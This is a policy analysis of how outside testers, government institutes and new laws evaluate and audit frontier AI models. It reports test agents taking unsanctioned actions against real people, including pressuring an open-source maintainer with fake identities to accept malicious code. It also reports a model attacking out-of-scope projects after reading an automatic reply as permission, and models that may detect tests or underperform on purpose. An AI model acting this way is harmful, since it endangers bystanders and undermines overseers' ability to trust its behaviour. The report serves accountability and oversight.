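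To certify a model as safe, a tester would need to know the most a determined attacker could get from it. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find that limit. It also mentioned concerns that someone might manipulate future AI systems to fail particular tests, which would hide what the systems can really do. Even an accurate score has to be linked to a realistic way of causing harm, and making that link often requires secret information about attackers.

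The cybersecurity test Zero Energy shows how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took a little over five hours and used about $50 worth of tokens. AISI described the result as a minimum and thought the models could probably do more.

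The test could also have made the models look more dangerous than they are. An error in the network's configuration gave them an easier start than AISI had intended, and no human defenders were watching. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The argument for certifying models anyway is that customers need a verdict on whether a model is safe. A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot can't weigh all these caveats, and without an official certificate it may trust the developer. It may also assume that a model is safe because a government institute has tested it, whatever AISI says about certification, just as people wrongly assume that a company is financially sound because it has been audited.

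That is a good reason to tell buyers more clearly what a test covered, but doing so would not make the tests more accurate. An official certificate would also make people less likely to keep looking for problems. A state could more safely certify something narrower, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised, and laws requiring developers to use outside auditors could include that check.

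The problem has persisted since 2024. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### The incident of July 2026

In late July AISI was comparing an old practice network for hacking with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI chose to connect its network to the internet because real attackers can use it and the agents needed to download tools, whereas Irregular had left its own network connected by mistake.

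According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

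AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases people had to be alert to avoid harm, and they avoided it only narrowly. The people at risk had no part in this British government test and may not live in Britain.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub, the platform where much of the behaviour had occurred, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. The incident became public on 4 August, when Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the disclosure.

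Meta had blamed its contractor, Irregular, for its own incident, but AISI had no contractor to blame and admitted several mistakes. It had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved, had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task appear impossible to solve by legitimate means. AISI did not treat this error as a full excuse, because some agents with the right instructions had behaved the same way.

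AISI promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that every task can be solved as intended. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes, and on 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

AISI investigated its own conduct in the incident, and its report names no official or minister as responsible. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but its list of publications up to 26 October includes no such review. If METR does the review, a private nonprofit will be checking a public body, the reverse of what most people would expect.

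AISI's disclosure was full and fairly quick, but that is weak evidence that public bodies are more open than companies, because Anthropic also took a week to disclose the three incidents it found in July. AISI's description of the behaviour as "precisely the kind" it "exists to uncover" was less convincing, because the runs were meant to compare two practice networks and AISI discovered the behaviour when a general security alarm went off.

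### The report on GPT-6 Astra

AISI then tested for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, it gave the model hacking tasks and watched whether Astra would attack simulated software projects outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

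When AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits explicitly, Astra still occasionally attacked. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

This was awkward for OpenAI, whose *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* stated that the model was less likely overall than its predecessor, Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. A simulation described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* supports that claim, with Astra receiving 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

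Both results may be right, because a model could break fewer rules in ordinary work and still go further than its predecessor when given a hard hacking task and no filter. OpenAI's comparison would matter more to a customer who wants help with spreadsheets, and AISI's to someone who maintains open-source software.

AISI warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation. AISI had also switched off filters that OpenAI designed to block such attacks. So 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public version would attack anyone.

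AISI published its report on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. Socket had described the findings in early September, so they were already public. But AISI criticized OpenAI in detail under its own name, even though it would need permission to test the company's next model. OpenAI did let it test GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Political control

A government can restrict what its testing institute publishes. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The officials also told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The centre continued to test models internally.

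The centre had already lost a director in April. He was a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House asked him to resign within days of his appointment. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His successor left after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent head.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the centre may soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, though that influence would not help customers who can no longer read its results.

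The centre still publishes some guidance. In October it and two security agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, including the use of independent outside auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance is useful for companies, but it doesn't include test results for particular models.

Government institutes also have good reasons to keep some results secret. Some findings would help attackers. Secret intelligence can make a state's tests better, but it can also make them harder to publish, because they may reveal what the intelligence agencies know. These are reasons to withhold details, but hardly to stop a whole series of reports.

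AISI is close to its government too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser when the UK government released the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. A year later, the Prime Minister saw the Zero Energy findings early and, the day before AISI published them, called for a clear line to keep people in control of AI.

A defender would say that AISI exists to inform the Prime Minister, and that it published the findings the next day. Its record in 2026 supports this defence. But the American centre also published its assessments until officials told it to stop, so a good record is little evidence of what AISI would do under a hostile government.

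### Dependence on the companies

AISI calls itself a "constructive partner" to developers. It can publish serious dangers it finds in a model, but it has no power to delay the release. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was still asking that month for the US government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

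OpenAI has lobbied for the American centre to keep its powers and receive more money. It may value the centre's work, which uncovered the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. But it also has a reason to prefer a civilian partner to security officials, who might call a model too risky and slow its release. Such strong support from a company the centre tests is likely to raise some suspicion.

One argument for cooperation is that it gets results. The institutes find flaws that developers then fix. A company that suddenly refused to work with AISI would also have to explain itself to the British government, which probably makes refusal less likely. But this does less to prevent quieter forms of pressure, such as giving the institute a model only a few days before release.

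Like METR, the institutes don't need permission to test models that anyone can download, so they can examine foreign open models more freely than closed models made closer to home. In July 2026, for example, they jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

### Trust in other countries

That result would have pleased American companies, and a reader in Beijing might doubt it for that reason. People outside Britain and the United States don't elect the governments that run the two institutes, but they bear some of the risk. In September, for example, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. The White House describes its aim as continued American leadership "for the benefit of the American people".

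AISI has some good answers to doubts about its impartiality. It has published findings favorable to Chinese developers. In July it reported that two of their open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can download those models and repeat the tests. AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and in 2026 it announced closer cooperation with Germany and with Australia's AI safety institute. Both institutes' governments also have an interest in accurate results, since they use the same models.

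An international network of government institutes met in Seoul in July to work on common methods, which would let an Australian tester check a British result on a released model. If the model were unreleased, the Australian tester would still need the developer's permission or would have to trust AISI's findings.

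## Laws and the White House accord

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require or regulate outside checks, but like AISI's voluntary agreements, most of their rules let the developer decide whether to release a model.

The rules also cover different things. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, outsiders test the model. In Illinois, they will examine whether the company has obeyed the law and kept its own published promises. California regulates the auditors. A bill in Congress would have outsiders judge whether a company's safety measures are good enough. The White House accord, which isn't a law, has them check whether the company's controls work as intended. A developer with a weak filter that works as designed could pass the accord's check and fail the bill's.

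### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act, and companies that sign it make commitments on outside evaluation that go beyond the Act. NPR reported that the Act only recommends outside evaluators, which is a fair description for companies that have not signed the Code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

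Signatories to the Code promise that independent external evaluators, as well as the developer, will test a model for each systemic risk. The Code allows two exceptions. A developer doesn't need an external evaluator if its model is at least as safe, for that risk, as an earlier model that met the Code's conditions. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

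The exception for similar models saves developers from repeating every test after a minor update. But developers make the comparison themselves, so a developer that underestimates a new model may skip the test that would have revealed the mistake.

The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search for an evaluator. Some evaluators get far less time than that to run their tests. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days before the model's release but got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, says tests often need at least 20 business days.

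The developer chooses the evaluator, which must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, good information security, and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. Any report the evaluator produces goes to the EU's AI Office as part of the developer's report on the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publishing one helps people assess or reduce the risk.

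Unlike the Code, the Act carries penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint experts to evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Meta is subject to these powers too, although it can try to show that it complies with the Act without using outside evaluators.

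### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. New York's RAISE Act only requires developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

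The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it.

The developer therefore writes much of the standard for its own audit. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, but it sets no safety thresholds. A developer that promises "appropriate safeguards" is much less likely to fail the audit than one that promises to block 99% of dangerous requests. Developers can also weaken a framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

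The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. A large accountancy firm could probably meet this condition by hiring a few specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the law does not define the term. The rule would surely exclude an auditor that owned shares in Anthropic, but it is less clear whether it would exclude Accenture, which earns money by helping to sell Anthropic's models.

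The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though the payment must not depend on the results. This rule offers limited protection because an auditor who reports violations may still lose next year's contract, as could happen under Gujarat's old system.

Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can make them read the materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but its list of recipients does not include the auditor. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees elsewhere may well notice that omission.

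Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's attorney general gets a copy with the same redactions and isn't entitled to the full report under the law's audit provisions, while the EU's AI Office sees much more.

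Illinois may also struggle to find enough auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Unlike the EU Code, the law makes no exception for a developer that searches for an auditor and fails to find one.

### California's register of auditors

California has done the opposite, regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and Senate Bill 813 lets the state give some of them a further credential as "independent verification organizations".

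From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits in California that assess a company's compliance with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the rules on independence. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

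The reference to business interests is broader than anything in the Illinois law and would probably rule out Accenture as an auditor of Anthropic. But a "covered" audit must concern compliance with state law, so METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating probably would not count, and METR could do such work without registering.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the second law, which does not require developers to hire a verification organization. These organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. Their operations and management must be independent of those companies, and each year they must report to the state on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

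SB 813 gives developers one reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of it under a state-recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier version in which a private body's certificate would have given a developer immunity from civil claims. With that immunity, a company could have had less reason to keep looking for faults.

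On 18 September, Newsom moved to speed up the system by ordering the state to publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and open the register that year. Mondaq gives both May and December as the register's deadline. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organizations inside frontier developers, which would involve the state in an arrangement that Anthropic offered voluntarily.

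### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reporting, with stricter duties for larger developers.

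Its audits would be more demanding than those in Illinois. An independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer could no longer pass just by keeping weak commitments. But the auditor would need a way to tell whether a risk is acceptable, and AISI does not yet think the science is good enough to certify a model as safe.

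Auditors would compete for work, but the government would license them and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. This would give auditors a reason not to be too lenient, which the Illinois law mostly fails to do. The threat would be weaker if faults came to light only after an accident, or if there were so few auditors that the government could not do without one.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of licensing, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

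If Congress passed the bill, developers might not need a separate audit for Illinois. The state can accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal audits are equivalent or stricter.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

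The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team will check whether these controls work, and so will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

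The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. None of the four commitments covers publication. They also set no criteria for an outside evaluator's independence, so Anthropic could probably count either Accenture or METR as its evaluator.

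The board committee's role is a useful addition because directors can overrule the people who build the models. Much of the evaluation described so far ends with a report to those people, who may be under pressure to release the next model. The accord also covers Meta, which rejected the EU Code, and it applies more than a year before the first audit in Illinois. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

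| Instrument and status, December 2026 | Is an outside check required? | Who qualifies? | Who appoints and pays? | What becomes public? | What happens on failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, in force | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Experts in the risk who can test models and protect secrets | Developer appoints; no public fund | At most a summary; AI Office sees the full report | Developer must not release a model whose risk it finds unacceptable; Commission can fine or restrict under the AI Act |
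| Illinois SB 315: signed, audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Competent auditors with no financial interest in the developer | Developer does both; fee can't depend on results | Summary and redacted report | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed, register due in 2027 | No | Registered auditors; optional state credential | A developer that wants an audit | Details of auditors | State can remove an auditor from the register |
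| FRONTIER Act: bill in Congress | Yes, for the largest developers | Organisations with a federal licence | Probably the developer, from competing auditors | Developers' reports on models and incidents | Government could revoke an auditor's licence |
| White House accord: voluntary, signed | Promised | "Independent" auditors or evaluators | Developer appoints; payment left open | No commitment | Board committee should ensure a fix |

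### One fault under three sets of rules

A developer might promise in its framework that a filter will block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. An outsider might then discover that the filter misses a third of them when a user spreads the request over several messages, a flaw some of the developer's staff already knew about.

In Illinois, the auditor would probably find this fault after release, because the audits are annual and not timed to model releases. The auditor would report a material deviation from the framework, explain it and recommend improvements. The developer would have 30 days to publish the report. It could reasonably remove the details of how to get past the filter, but would have to say that it had removed something for public safety.

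The attorney general could then sue, because a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the law covers. If the developer had also claimed publicly that the filter met its target, that claim could be a separate violation. But the law gives the state no power to take the model off the market. The developer would have to report the faulty filter within 72 hours only if it led to serious harm, because otherwise it would not count as a "critical safety incident".

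The developer would have fared better in the audit by promising less. If its framework had promised only a "strong" filter, the auditor might have had no deviation to report, even though users would face the same danger.

Under the EU Code, an outside evaluator should test the model before release and so could find the fault while the developer can still fix it easily. A filter that misses a third of dangerous requests is evidence of risk even if the developer has kept every promise in its framework. But an evaluator who tests only the model might never learn that staff knew about the fault, which an auditor in Illinois could discover from internal messages.

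The developer would then decide whether the risk was acceptable. If it judged the risk unacceptable, the Code would require it to make the model safer before release. If it released the model anyway, the AI Office would have the evaluator's findings and could disagree with its decision. The Commission could demand a stronger filter or restrict the model, and could also fine the developer at least 15 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

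None of this would have happened if the developer had used an exception. For example, if it had decided that the new model was as safe as its predecessor and needed no outside test, nobody independent would have tried the filter before release.

Under the accord, the auditor would report that a control was not working as intended, and the board committee would be expected to have it fixed. A committee that took the report seriously could stop sales the same day, faster than any regulator. If it did nothing, it would break a promise to the president and the public, but the accord provides no penalty. Whether the public ever found out would depend on the auditor's contract. METR's terms at Anthropic would let it publish such a finding, whereas a tester under the terms in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts would need OpenAI's permission.

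### Why companies support the rules

Malackowski and Malackowski note that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law, and call it rare for regulated companies to stand alongside the legislators who regulate them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI also supported both California bills. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed the audits in the FRONTIER Act, though OpenAI has not endorsed the whole bill.

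Zuckerberg and Trump are among those who see such support as a good sign. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" that each company's technology will work as intended. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Both men signed the accord, so they are not neutral, but a company that asks for a binding audit does give up some freedom. The software industry is divided over these laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because it feared that each place would set its own rules.

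Others doubt that companies will supervise themselves well. Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, told CBS News that companies probably will not take strong enough measures "without the government stepping in". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's register law, said industry cannot be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

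Miller and Kokotajlo argue for laws, so they have no reason to object when a company supports one. Their criticism applies more directly to how much the rules leave to the companies. The accord's signatories will write their own standards. In California, the working groups that advise the state on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies. This is understandable, since few others know the technology as well, but it also gives the companies a say in what their auditors look for.

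The Illinois law exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from its audits, so it offers little support for the common suspicion that large companies welcome regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. A more plausible commercial motive is that they want one national rule instead of several state ones. A national rule would save money without necessarily making anyone less safe, if it was at least as strict as the state rules.

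Support for the Illinois law is weak evidence of good faith because the law requires so little of the companies that backed it. They will still choose the auditor, write most of the standard, redact the report and decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's support for the audits in the FRONTIER Act is stronger evidence, because those auditors could find the company's safety measures inadequate even if it had kept every promise, and they could lose their licences for being too lenient.

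## Proposed rules for dividing the work

Under the EU Code of Practice, developers are supposed to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and Illinois forbids auditors from having a "financial interest" in a developer, but neither defines its term. Researchers, evaluators and companies have proposed more precise rules, most of them since 2025. Few of these proposals are binding, and many of their authors have a stake in the outcome. For example, Brundage's coauthors include three people from METR and two from Apollo Research, which would do some of the auditing they recommend.

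### Which tasks to give to outsiders

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers belong to, sets out the developers' own position. It holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, because a company's staff know its systems best. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own tests, examine the same safety claim with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

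If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a danger threshold for autonomous AI research, an outsider who reruns the tests may find a scoring mistake or discover that a small change in wording raises the score. A reviewer may also notice that a biological weapons test measures only general knowledge of microbiology.

Internal work is clearly necessary, since no outsider can watch every training run. But the Forum also lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply those assessors should look, and most other proposals try to limit that discretion. Extra staff who help a developer run its own tests do not act as a check on that developer.

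*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, developed at Oxford, for deciding who should write the tests. A company that writes its own tests may make them too easy, while a government may lack the skill to write good ones. The method considers four possible developers: a government, a government working with a contractor, an outside group funded by a grant, and the AI company itself. It then applies nine criteria in a two-step sort to find developers who are both capable and suitable.

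The most capable party may not be the most suitable. A company is probably the most capable of writing a test for its own monitoring software, because it knows how the software works. But it is less suitable because it would like the software to pass, so a grant to an outside group might be better even if the work took longer. A government would probably have to take part in a test that depends on secret intelligence about weapons.

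Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between developing a test and running it is sometimes blurred. This limits the method, because a company that runs a government's test on its own model could still stop too early or leave out a useful tool.

### How much an evaluator may see

Evaluators often get too little access to support a confident conclusion, and there has been no common way to describe the access they get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. It describes access to the model as black-box (the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs), grey-box (the evaluator also sees some of the model's workings) or white-box (the evaluator sees all of them).

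| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the chain of thought | Subjects covered in training, the system prompt, the developer's statements about its own tests, how well safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each answer | Also detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
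| AL3 | White-box, including the model's internal states and its safety filters | Also full test reports, transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

An evaluator with black-box access may have to ask a question hundreds of times to learn how often the model gets it right. If the developer reveals the probability of each possible answer, the evaluator can estimate this with far fewer queries. Fine-tuning can bring out a dangerous ability that the model's training had hidden. White-box access can help an evaluator detect that a model is underperforming on purpose, or find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour).

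One kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. An evaluator with the whole training dataset but only black-box access to the model would still find many backdoors very hard to detect. An evaluator who receives a thousand pages of internal reports but has only four days to read them gains little from them.

Charnock and colleagues mean the levels to match three standards in the EU Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own reading, and they admit that the Code allows others. In 2025 Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even AL1 would have given them much more time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. As of January 2026, they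 knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### Secrets on both sides

Developers want to protect their models, but evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. Evaluators usually send these questions to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer may be able to read them. If the questions end up in training data, the next model may do well on the test without being any safer.

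*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, and the owner wants to watch what the evaluator does with it, which may reveal the test.

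They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's cars contained software that recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the pollution controls at other times. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

One remedy is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control. Another is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that can run a test without showing either side the other's material. In an early demonstration, however, the evaluator could still see the model's architecture.

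The technique has since advanced. In August 2026 AVERI, Miles Brundage's organisation, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google was never allowed to see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot used both hardware evidence of what was running and approved redactions of the code. But it could not verify everything, and Google remained part of the chain of trust, so people who suspect Google of cheating have less reason to be satisfied.

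Keeping an evaluator's methods secret from a developer prevents the developer from helping to improve them. After ARC tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if they then have to rediscover things the developer already knows. That seems right for a test evaluators want to reuse. Secrecy matters less in an investigation of a past incident, because the records already exist and later training can't change how the model behaved.

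### How much confidence an audit deserves

A three-week audit and a three-year audit can both conclude that a model is safe. To help readers tell such audits apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The costs below are their very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor does | What could still escape notice |
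|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests one system, reads selected documents, interviews key staff | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats some of the company's tests, interviews staff across departments, checks that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
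| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examines any system or decision and reviews major ones as they happen | Deception that reaches the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Checks hardware and records with several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The higher levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might find that a public chatbot is well guarded without learning that the company has a more capable internal model with wider permissions. Or the company might relax a filter the week after the audit. The paper therefore proposes that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. If a company refuses access without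 a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

AAL-4 is for a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Tamper-evident records would show how the company had used its computing power, so a secret training run would leave a gap in them. Auditors would take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering, inspect buildings at short notice, and pay whistleblowers who reported hidden computers. The auditing teams would work separately, so a company that fooled one would still have to fool the others.

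Countries might need this much assurance for an agreement between the United States and China, since neither would accept the other's word. But nobody could provide it in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company that spends billions on computers could easily afford AAL-2.

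### Rules on conflicts of interest

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. METR's staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Under the standard, an evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and its pay must not depend on its findings. It must also have enough technical access to assess what it claims to assess.

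Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it does not remove the reason for bias. Brundage and colleagues therefore want stricter rules:

- Lead auditors may own no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit must disclose theirs. A ban for everyone could exclude too many experts, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly.
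- People must wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. If a long wait would leave too few experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else's lead.
- An audit firm must not depend heavily on one client. In other fields the limit is often 10% or 15% of annual fees, but it may have to be higher here because there are so few frontier developers.
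- Public registers should list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.
- Firms must keep audits strictly separate from other work, such as consulting.

The last rule would be difficult for Accenture, which both evaluates Anthropic's models and helps sell them. The rule on moving between jobs has a loophole, because a lead auditor could put her name to work done by a developer's former employee. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

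### Who chooses and pays

None of these rules stops a developer from replacing a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Koivula and Tlaie would take the choice away from developers. Their model is the German inspection system that began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and killed someone. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the TÜV, whose inspectors now check cars and medical devices. The AI version would work like this:

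1. Each leading company pays about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the spending levels of 2025, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million.
2. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and decides which evaluators are qualified.
3. The fund, not the company, chooses an evaluator and pays it.
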